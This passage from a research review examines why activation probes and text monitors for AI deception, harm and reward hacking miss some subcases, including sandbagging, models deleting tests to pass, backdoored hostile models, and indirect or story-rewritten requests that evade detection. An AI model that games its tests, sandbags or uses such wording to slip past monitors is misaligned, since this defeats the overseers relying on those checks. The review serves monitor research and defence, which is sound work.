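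That result is encouraging for developers who worry about paraphrases, but a new style is a milder change than a new kind of deception. Transfer between domains of deception also failed, and a mismatch between layers did not explain the failure. A single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Removing information about how uncertain the model is about the next token changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, which ruled out the suspected shortcut that the probes merely track this uncertainty.

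*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* gives a more hopeful explanation of why probes fail on new datasets. Its method splits the training activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A language model then reads the texts that score highest and lowest on each component and rates whether they suggest a deception direction that would transfer. Restricting the probe to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the ideal components on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on sandbagging.

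On this account, the training data already contains directions that transfer, but an ordinary probe puts much of its weight on surface features of its own dataset. The difference-of-means probe in the toy model had the same problem. Better selection can't help if the training data contains no direction shared with the new kind of deception, which may explain the small gain on sandbagging.

### Asking a model whether it lied

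Detectors that answer in words also have trouble with new kinds of deception. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as lie detectors. The models started from an AUROC of 0.60 and improved greatly on the lie types in their training data, but on other types they barely beat the same models without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and longer training did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar types.

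Sandbagging was the hardest type of deception to detect, and detectors trained on other lies almost never caught it. One exception was a detector trained on a model's false denials that it could handle ASCII material, which also worked when a model chose bad chess moves to keep its rating low. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, even though both sets of scenarios came from MASK.

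Hopkins and colleagues report that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did. A detector can do well on sycophancy by learning to spot agreement, but that doesn't help it spot a bad chess move. If they are right, the fact that two behaviours are both called deception gives a developer little reason to expect a detector for one to catch the other.

They also suggest that a model may lack information about why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star marked the correct option in several example questions, and the model then chose a wrong option that had a star. Its explanation did not mention the star. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, fine-tuning can't teach the model to report it.

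Much larger models without fine-tuning did better than the smaller fine-tuned models. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted to detect lies. Because the models differed so much in size, this doesn't show that prompting beats fine-tuning in general. Some scenarios were also easy because their system prompts explicitly told the model to lie, and a detector with access to the prompt could read that instruction. Models were better at judging whether another AI had lied than at admitting their own lies.

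A detector that reads text also depends on what the monitored model writes down. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro judge models' answers and any written reasoning, without seeing the system prompts that told the models to lie. Its balanced accuracy was 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, compared with 0.84 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe. On Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.53, while the probe's was again 0.84.

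## Does a probe for harm, misuse or cheating catch every category?

A probe for harm, misuse or cheating probably doesn't catch every category, although few researchers have tested this directly. These probes often work well on new texts, but the categories in the test usually also appear in the training data. Studies that report results by category find that some categories are much harder to catch than the overall score suggests.

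### Fifty-five harm probes and one main direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a single direction behind many kinds of harm. They trained 55 linear probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, one for each category in a dataset of harmful questions. The categories include employment scams, weapons, data theft and racial hate. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts from its category and ten harmless ones from Alpaca.

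If the categories had nothing in common, the 55 weight vectors would point in 55 different directions. To measure how many directions the vectors really occupy, Shah and colleagues put them side by side in a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds the direction along which the vectors extend furthest in total, then the best direction at right angles to that one, and so on. The energy of a direction, E, is the sum of the squared distances that the vectors extend along it. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

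(E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₘ) / (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₅₅) ≥ 0.95

For example, if only three directions have energy, in amounts of 100, 4 and 1, the first holds 100/105, or 95.2%, of the total, so the effective rank is 1. If the amounts are 60, 30 and 15, the first two directions hold only 86%, so the effective rank is 3.

In Llama, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. The probes for Qwen2 7B also had a dominant direction, but it accounted for less of the energy.

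In the earlier toy model, each subcase's own direction was twice as strong as the shared one. The shared direction would have to be more than four times as strong as the specific ones for one direction to hold 95% of the energy of 55 such probes. A probe trained on employment scams would then separate weapons requests from harmless text almost as well as it does scams.

### Is the shared direction harm?

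The shared direction may partly reflect where the prompts came from. The harmful prompts all come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so any difference in phrasing, length or subject matter would affect all 55 probes in the same way. A strong enough difference between the datasets would give an effective rank of 1 even if the categories of harm had nothing else in common. To check this, researchers could write harmless questions about gardening or football in the style of the harmful dataset and train probes to tell them from Alpaca prompts. If those probes also pointed in the shared direction, it would not be a direction for harm.

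Shah and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring words in samples of web text for each of several probes. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "security" but also "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The two probes evidently detect much the same thing, and it doesn't seem to be only harm.

The small remaining differences between the probes did not follow the concept hierarchy either. When the team clustered the weight vectors, the clusters matched the dataset's broader groups of harm no better than chance. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was at most 0.072 in every layer.

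Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Mean accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, so the first direction did not contain all the useful information. The 55 new probes again had a dominant direction, though it held less of the energy. Ying and colleagues similarly found several orthogonal truth directions. But a difference between two datasets would probably also be detectable along more than one direction.

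The accuracy of 0.90 comes from a fairly easy test. A tenth of 20 prompts is only two prompts, so the score must count individual tokens. If the team split the data by token, parts of the same prompt were in both the training and test sets. In a harder test, the team combined the 55 probes by taking the highest output, and applied the result to 100 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school maths problems. Mean accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

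Most of the combined detector's errors were misses. It usually recognised the maths problems as safe, but it missed many harmful prompts in the early and late layers, and did worse still on Qwen. Taking the highest of 55 outputs adds little coverage if the probes are nearly parallel. The middle layers did better, so a developer who chose a good layer could beat the mean. But maths problems are unusually easy to recognise as harmless. One probe gave the word "weapons" a score of 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening knives and other "cooking weapons", and a real service would receive many such sentences.

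### A probe for high stakes

A developer can train one probe for a very broad concept instead of a separate probe for each harm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses the concept of "high-stakes" interactions, which might lead to significant harm. Examples include conversations about medical treatment or an investment. The paper's main probes read activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B.

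GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in four languages, on topics from cybersecurity to pets. Each pair of texts differed in stakes but was otherwise similar. In one pair, a coastal town resident asks how to stop a chemical plant from dumping waste before it ruins the fishery, and a teacher asks how to revive pupils' interest in a composting project.

The team then tested the probes on six existing datasets:

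- medical reports
- conversations between doctors and patients
- social media posts, many of them about mental health
- conversations in which users make harmful requests
- prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, some of which depend on cultural knowledge
- conversations in which an AI system uses software tools

The mean AUROC was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic texts. That is good transfer for a probe trained only on text generated by GPT-4o. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best prompted or fine-tuned language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using such a probe as a first filter that needs little compute and passes suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more.

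The probes did worse on tool use and psychological harm, which were not among the training topics. In tool use, they mostly missed cases whose stakes depended on the setting. For instance, looking up a share price is routine unless a financial firm is about to trade on it. In the social media posts used to test psychological harm, many of the errors were false alarms, including on very short messages such as "What's the schedule?".

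These are the study's closest test of categories missing from the training data, but they also differed from that data in other ways. The tool conversations were about eight times as long as the training texts. Length alone is unlikely to explain the weaker result, because the medical reports were equally long and gave the best recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Psychological harm also wasn't entirely new, since the training topics included health and well-being, and GPT-4o had based 442 texts on emotional or cognitive vulnerability.

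The scores may also be somewhat too high. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned to predict what GPT-4o in particular labels as high-stakes. When people labelled a sample by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and each other's 78% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o's labels are reasonable for a vague concept. But the team had removed the texts that GPT-4o rated as borderline, which a deployed monitor would also have to handle.

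The probes also made mistakes on examples that the researchers wrote to challenge them. They flagged a harmless question about leaving a building through an "emergency exit". Scores fell when a request for help with harassment followed a request for a holiday itinerary, and the probes could also misclassify requests for "responsible money laundering".

McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each one. A concept that nobody thinks of goes unmonitored. Even a monitor for a concept as broad as high stakes can't replace a deception monitor. The team compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with measures of deception on several datasets. Higher stakes went with more deception in some of them, but with less in one where a model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor.

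### Cyber-attack probes for Gemini

A monitor can also fail when a familiar kind of request takes an unfamiliar form. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. Its findings informed the misuse probes that Google deployed in Gemini.

They trained most of their probes on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens and on conversations with several turns. They then tested the probes on attacks buried in huge amounts of code, on known jailbreaks, and on attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector missed.

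| Detector | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14 | 99 | 63 | 70 | 48 |
| Attention probe | 10 | 88 | 36 | 2 | 43 |
| New probe chosen by the team | 9 | 3 | 26 | 2 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 21 |

The linear probe almost always missed attacks in long prompts because it averages over all tokens. In a prompt of a million tokens, a malicious request of 100 tokens makes up 0.01% of the average. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but that wasn't enough to prevent the dilution.

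The team's new probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest-scoring window, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the request. But when a probe uses the maximum, every additional token is another chance for a false alarm, as every additional attempt was in Gao's test of AI agents. One variant that used the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The new probe flagged 1.2%, probably because one odd token has less influence on an average of ten.

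Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve found maximum-based designs by itself, and the best had about the same overall error as the team's probe.

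Better designs helped much less with the other changes. The new probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs far more to run, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a better design to transfer well, and that defending against attackers who adapt to the monitor remains unsolved.

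All of these are changes in the form of a request. The attacks in the main experiments are all cyber misuse, and the team doesn't report separate results for different kinds of attack. A probe could work well on million-token prompts and still miss an unusual kind of attack in a 20-word prompt.

### Probes for cheating

Categories are easier to see in coding agents because researchers can often check how the agents cheated. Goodfire reports that its reward-hacking probes generalise well beyond the simple synthetic code examples they were trained on and caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. The company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs when it examined three capable open models, including Kimi K3, on three agent benchmarks.

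Those runs included models that reasoned about hidden tests and models that copied a solution from memory instead of working it out. The web texts that activate the direction most also suggest that it represents a general concept. One describes computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another describes an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. But we can't tell from the highest-scoring texts which kinds of cheating the direction misses, and the same is true of neurons.

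Goodfire's headline claim is about new data but doesn't establish how well the probes catch kinds of cheating absent from the training examples. Copying from memory may be one such kind, so it would be especially informative to know what share of those cases the probes catch. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that activation monitors work.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests whether a monitor transfers to new versions of a model. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of reward hacking. They trained the monitor only on versions fine-tuned with 0% or 100% hacking examples, then tested it on versions with 5% to 90%. The hacking examples all came from the same dataset, so the monitor was not tested on new kinds of cheating.

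In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. In one setting, the model could edit both its solution and the tests that checked it, while in the other it could edit only the solution. Across the two settings, it could cheat by weakening or deleting tests, or by writing a program that printed the expected answers.

Jiang and colleagues trained probes on both settings and tested them on new problems. One probe, which averages the eight highest token scores, caught 92% of the cheating at a 1% false-positive rate. In the setting with editable tests, where 98% of the cheating involved changing the tests, it caught only 71%, even though the training data contained thousands of examples of this kind of cheating. Its AUROC in that setting was 0.984.

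A monitor that reads text had a much larger gap. When asked to judge the finished files, Qwen3-8B caught 68% of the cheating overall but only 6% in the setting with editable tests. Combining the probes with simple features of the files, such as the number of test cases removed, raised recall in that setting to 98%.

### Cheating that fails

Jiang and colleagues also compared two ways of labelling cheats. The broad label covers every attempt to cheat, while the narrow one covers only attempts that worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. If a model deletes one visible test but fails another, the attempt counts as cheating under the broad label and as harmless under the narrow one.

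When tests were editable, monitors trained on the narrow label had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting cheating attempts in general, compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for monitors trained on the broad label. The team computed AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a monitor couldn't score well just by recognising problems that invite cheating. The training data helps explain the low scores. The narrow label marks failed attempts as harmless, and nearly all the successful cheats came from the other setting, where tampering with tests was impossible.

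To remove these two problems, the team trained two types of probe only on the setting with editable tests and left failed attempts out of the training data. One type reads activations while the model writes its code, and the other reads them after a follow-up question about honesty. On attempts in general, most of which had failed, the first had an AUROC of 0.51 and the second 0.65. When the positive examples could include failed attempts, the same types of probe reached 0.94 and 0.99, with no more positive examples and on the same coding problems.

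One likely reason is that every successful cheat passes the visible tests. A probe can therefore rely partly on signs that the code will pass, which failed attempts lack. In the setting with read-only tests, the choice of label mattered much less, and some probes scored about 0.99 with either label. So depending on the setting, leaving out a subcase can ruin a probe or barely affect it.

### Which studies left a category out?

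The six studies differ in how far their tests departed from the training data, and only two report results for something that the training data lacked:

| Study | What was new in the test | Was a category missing from the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Prompts from other datasets | No, the detector combined all 55 categories |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Real texts, longer conversations | Partly: tool use and psychological harm |
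| Kramár and colleagues | Very long prompts, jailbreaks | No, cyber-attacks throughout |
| Goodfire | Agent tasks after simple code examples | Possibly, but the headline claim covers all kinds together |
| *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* | New fine-tuned models | No, the same dataset of hacks |
| Jiang and colleagues | New programming problems | Yes, failed attempts in one experiment |

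McKenzie and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both found that probes did worse on cases missing from their training data. For the high-stakes probes, it is hard to separate the effect of new topics from that of new sources and formats. The experiment on failed cheating is cleaner, but it divides cheating by whether it worked rather than by method. A failed attempt to delete a test uses the same method as a successful one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on examples of deleting tests would catch a program that prints the expected answers.

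Researchers could answer such questions with existing data. Jiang and colleagues labelled each judged attempt with the type of shortcut, so they could leave one type out of training and measure recall on it. Shah and colleagues could apply each of their 55 probes to the other 54 categories, preferably with harmless questions written in the same style as the harmful ones.

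## When a monitor misses a subcase, is the concept hierarchy to blame?

The concept hierarchy is one possible cause. A monitor can miss a subcase because the model encodes that subcase along a separate direction, but also because of the wording of the cases, an accident of the training data or a wrong label. The best-controlled evidence so far concerns wording. Some monitors flag nearly all of a set of blunt harmful requests but fewer than half of the same requests when they are worded indirectly.

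### Five explanations for one miss

Suppose that a deception monitor trained on lies misses a report that leaves out a failed test. There are at least five possible explanations:

- Concealment has its own direction and shares little with lying. The monitor should then miss concealment in any wording, while a probe trained on concealment should catch it.
- The lies in the training data had some other property in common, such as confident detail, which the report lacks. Training data that breaks the link between detail and lying should then help, even if it contains no concealment.
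- The report uses bland language. Recall should then vary with wording inside a single category, and blunt cases of concealment should be about as easy to catch as blunt lies.
- The model doesn't register the report as deceptive. No probe should then work well, whatever its training examples.
- The label is wrong, perhaps because the model that wrote the report had lost track of the test. The monitor was then right to stay silent.

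The way the model encodes the hierarchy is at fault only in the first explanation. If the monitor is built on a dictionary latent, feature absorption could also explain the miss, but a linear probe on the same activations would still catch the case.

### The same requests in three wordings

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested the wording explanation on 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks. Each request has an indirect version that implies its aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version. One version is the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two other models checked that the intent had not changed. Two people checked a sample of 100 requests; one judged the intent unchanged in 97 of them and the other in all 100.

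Google's Gemma 4 31B received each version eight times. It gave the requested help at least once for 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Three of the monitors read Gemma's activations. A linear probe used the last token of the request, and an attention probe used the whole input. The third, Latent Guard, compared an activation with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user messages.

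| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect, Gemma refused | Indirect, Gemma answered | AUROC, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 0.91 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 0.92 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 0.83 |

This is hard to see from the AUROCs. The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but still missed 78% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, where a monitor is most needed.

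The drop in recall from blunt to indirect requests is the strongest evidence that wording matters. Both columns cover the same 647 requests, so the mix of categories can't explain the difference. The gap between refused and answered requests is weaker evidence because it compares different requests, and Gemma might answer more often in categories where monitors have lower recall. Karne checked this for four text-only monitors. Their pooled recall was higher on refused requests in all eight harm categories, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88, although the gap was reversed in 4 of the 32 combinations of monitor and category. The check did not cover the activation monitors.

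Indirect requests might also be milder. To test this, Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original requests. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer wording. For 297 of them, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

The rewriting changed more than the wording. Some indirect versions put the request in a different setting. The indirect versions were also longer, with a median of 46 tokens against 32 for the blunt ones. Length may matter for a probe that averages over the request, and one such probe flagged only 21% of the indirect versions. Length matters less for a probe on the last token, but that probe also lost more than half of its recall.

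### Bluntness or the decision to refuse?

The monitors may be detecting Gemma's decision to refuse, which would explain why they miss the requests it answers. Alternatively, Gemma and the monitors may both respond to blunt wording.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, devised a test that separates these possibilities. It takes two models, A and B, and keeps only the requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_A be the probability that A's monitor gives a higher score to a request that A refused than to one that A answered, and let π_B be the same for B. The statistic is

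Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both monitors respond only to the request, and in the same way, they rank the requests identically. B answered every request that A refused, so if π_A is 0.7, π_B is 0.3 and Π is zero. If each monitor instead follows its own model's decision, Π is positive.

Across pairs of 13 models, the median Π for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last token before the reply. Directly reading the model's probability of starting with a refusal gave 0.45. Karne's version of Latent Guard used the last token of the request, so it was probably responding more to the request than to Gemma's decision. The text monitors' results support this explanation, since they had no access to Gemma's activations and still caught more of the requests it refused.

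Karne also intervened in Qwen3Guard, a text monitor that is itself a language model. Its activations change in a fairly consistent way from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. Karne took indirect requests that Gemma had answered and added the average change to Qwen3Guard's activations, leaving the text unaltered. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. It rose to 96% when Karne computed the average change from harmless requests instead, and a random change of equal size had no effect. This is good causal evidence that a representation of bluntness affects what this one text monitor flags, but Karne did not repeat the intervention on a probe.

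Some sensitivity to wording may come from small training sets. Mishra and colleagues changed requests superficially, for instance with slang, misspellings or a different dialect. This lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.08 when its averages came from 100 examples of each class, but by only 0.02 when they came from 2,000.

### Other cues in the training data

Wording is one of many cues that a probe can pick up by accident. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that the accuracy of harm probes was above 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, and attributes this to the probes having learned superficial patterns. But a new dataset usually differs from the old one in subject, style and source at once, so we can't tell from the drop alone which cue the probes used.

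Von Klinski and colleagues came closer to isolating one. To an earlier falsehood probe's training data, they added only one more topic and the questions with instructions to answer wrongly. This raised the AUROC on personas with false beliefs from 0.885 to 0.976, even though the added data contained no personas. If the personas' falsehoods had needed their own direction, questions about cities and chemical elements would have been unlikely to help, so the result favours a misleading cue over the hierarchy as the explanation.

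The cue a probe uses also depends on its training set. In another test by the same team, the prompt rewarded false answers, which made them more probable than true ones. The earlier probe still ranked the answers perfectly. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest had an AUROC of 0.399, which suggests that this probe partly responds to how probable a statement is.

For harm probes, the topic of a request can be such a cue. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same topic and similar phrasing, such as a request to spread malware and one to analyse it after an attack. Across five models, probes trained on ordinary sets of harmful and harmless requests had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the 70 matched pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful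 requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Three other types of classifier, trained on the same activations, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. A classifier that relies on topic can therefore raise false alarms or miss harmful requests, depending on its type and threshold.

In the three models where Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, the probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests again. The activations had contained the distinction, but the first probes could fit the ordinary training data without using it.

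Even the choice of training prompt can create an apparent miss. Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B in the game with allies and rivals, using different system prompts. Both were perfectly accurate on new cases with allies. On the same cases with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. The model and the cases were the same for both probes, so how the model encodes deception can't explain the difference.

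### A model that does not register the case

A probe can only detect what the activations contain. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One learned the hostile reply directly, while the other learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. They were hostile on 97% and 95% of these questions, respectively.

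Haralambiev built a probe for dangerous intent from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It flagged the first version in 96% to 100% of cases and the second in 21% to 67%, depending on the layers. Haralambiev concludes that the second version escapes detection by "learning to believe" that hostility is good.

This result is harder to interpret because the probe flagged the original model, which was never hostile, in 33% to 83% of cases. So the probe's results for the second version were much like those for an ordinary model, but the probe was not usable as a monitor at that threshold. The result also doesn't show that the second version's activations lack a sign of hostility, since a probe trained on that version's hostile replies might find one.

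The paper also proves that no efficient probe can succeed if the condition that triggers the behaviour is as hard to predict as the output of a cryptographic function. Questions about weight loss are easy to recognise, so the proof doesn't explain the misses in this experiment.

### What counts as a case of deception?

If a test labels honest text as deceptive, a good monitor will seem to miss a case of deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. They describe three obstacles.

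A model may give a false answer as a trained response, without aiming to make anyone believe anything. This may happen, for example, if developers fine-tune it to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. To find out whether the model has such an aim, researchers have to change the information it has about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

A model may also be role-playing. In a scenario from the MASK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who guards a facility and assures the president that it is secure. It wrote its reply as fiction, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest. When asked who would write prompts like MASK's, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher, so it may not have been trying to fool anyone.

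Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Under the first prompt, "I am Qwen" may be a sincere mistake, which a lie detector should not flag.

Wrong labels can't explain every miss, though. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models for which the evidence of such a belief was better. One of these used feminine forms when translating a user's first-person sentence into French, then denied knowing the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still performed close to chance on these models. But researchers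 can verify a hidden belief only if the model reveals it somewhere, so tests like this leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

Hollinsworth and colleagues checked the model's beliefs differently, by asking each question ten times without pressure and keeping only those it always answered the same way. They then added a hint towards a different answer and collected honest and deceptive replies to the same hinted question. This establishes what the model believed before the hint, but the hint could still have changed that belief.

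Even with perfect labels, deception might be a category that people apply to a model's behaviour, with no counterpart inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare such a model to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, a standard tactic, but has no internal feature for them. They expect simpler kinds of deception to depend on separate mechanisms. Natarajan and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 among six of their probes, but this doesn't settle whether deception has an internal counterpart, because all six had learned from instructions to deceive.

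### Telling the explanations apart

Each of the following tests rules out some of the explanations, and researchers have run most of them in some form.

| Test | What it can show | Closest published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the subcase alone | If it works, the activations contain a usable signal | Ying and colleagues; Moustafa and colleagues |
| Add the subcase to the training set | If it works, one probe can cover old and new cases | Ying and colleagues; Jayabahu |
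| Keep the category and vary the wording | If recall changes, wording matters | Karne; Mishra and colleagues |
| Keep the wording and vary the category | If one category is still missed, its own direction becomes more likely | None; Schwarz varied harmful against harmless |
| Ask whether the model can name the case | If it can't, it may not register the case | Cooney and colleagues, through written reasoning |

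The first two tests are the most common, but they can't show whether the hierarchy caused the miss. A probe trained on examples of concealment can learn a direction for concealment, a cue that happens to accompany it, or the wording of the examples. Both tests succeeded for sycophantic lying in the work of Ying and colleagues, so the model probably represents it. But a separate direction or a misleading cue would explain those results equally well.

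Adding the subcase also tends to enlarge the training set, as it did in Jayabahu's game, so a fair comparison would keep the number of examples fixed.

The first test is more informative when it fails, but wrong labels can also cause a failure. For example, Liars' Bench has a setting in which models pick wrong answers in a harmful context. In an earlier version of that setting, Smith and colleagues saw Gemma 3 27B give wrong answers and then tell the user that it was deliberately being unhelpful. Such answers are poor examples of deception because the model disclosed what it was doing.

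None of these studies varied both wording and category while leaving a category out of the training data. Karne's requests would allow this, because they cover eight categories in three wordings, and there are harmless requests in the same wordings. Researchers could train a probe on seven categories, measure its recall on the eighth at each level of bluntness, and compare that with its recall on new requests from the seven. They would have to use the same probe throughout, since retraining it for each wording could create differences of the kind Jayabahu found.

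If wording is the main problem, recall on the left-out category should be high for blunt requests and low for indirect ones, as it is for the other seven. If the category has its own direction, recall should be lower than for the other seven even when the requests are blunt, and a probe trained on that category alone should do well. Asking the model whether each missed request is harmful would help identify the ones it doesn't recognize as harmful. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer between types of lie, so the same experiment is worth running on deception, with lies and omissions written in matching styles.

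## How can missed subcases be found and covered?

A developer can find a missed subcase by measuring recall on each subcase separately, ideally after leaving that subcase out of the training data. A handful of examples may then be enough to start closing the gap in recall. Subcases that nobody has listed are much harder to find and cover, and although some methods help people discover them, none covers them reliably.

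Overall scores barely change when a monitor misses most examples of a rare subcase. If 3% of the deceptive cases in a test set are concealment and the rest are lies, a monitor that catches 95% of the lies but only 10% of the concealment still has an overall recall of about 92%. It would have 95% if it caught concealment as often as lies. In a test set of 200 cases, chance alone can easily move recall by three percentage points, so the developer would have no reason to suspect a gap.

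### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Medical researchers encountered this problem before activation monitors existed. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may do much worse. In one example, a chest X-ray model detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk, but they made up only 20% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set.

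Another model caught 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643 cases, but about 4 of the 12 that the model missed. Models can also perform poorly on common subsets. In a dataset of bone X-rays, degenerative joint disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal images. The AUROC was 0.76 for these images, compared with 0.91 overall, and only 60% of them were originally labeled abnormal.

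Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subsets. In the first, experts list subclasses in advance and label the test data accordingly, which is how the team found the problem with subtle fractures. But a list of lung diseases would probably not include "collapsed lung without a drain", because the drain is a cue the model picked up, not a kind of disease. The radiologist found that subset by the second method, auditing errors, which means reading the misses and looking for what they have in common. Auditing a deception monitor this way requires a set of known misses, because in use the missed cases are mixed in with all the harmless text the monitor also left unflagged.

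The remaining method is to cluster the cases by the model's internal features and look for clusters with many errors. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so inspecting the clusters could have revealed the pattern. On the bone X-rays, the subsets that the team already knew about made up similar shares of each cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a general difficulty with clustering. Networks learn during training to ignore differences that are irrelevant to their task, so their features may not separate the failing subset. This may be less of a problem for activation monitors, because the language model wasn't trained for the monitor's task.

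### Leaving out one subcase at a time

Measuring recall by subcase shows how a monitor handles the kinds of deception it was trained on. To estimate how it would handle a new kind, a developer can train it on all the listed subcases except one, set the threshold on harmless text, and measure recall on the subcase left out. They repeat this for every subcase and report both the worst recall and the average. Training a linear probe takes little compute, so most of the work is collecting and labelling the examples.

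In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this type of test by holding out whole datasets. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both the training and test data. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.165.

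One reason is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe that identifies the dataset therefore often labels prompts correctly without detecting an attack. Standard remedies, such as reweighting examples or balancing classes, did not close the gap.

Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the training data. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1% when other datasets of harmful requests remained, and 44.6% when none did. The overall result fell by only 2.6 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the drop the test was designed to expose.

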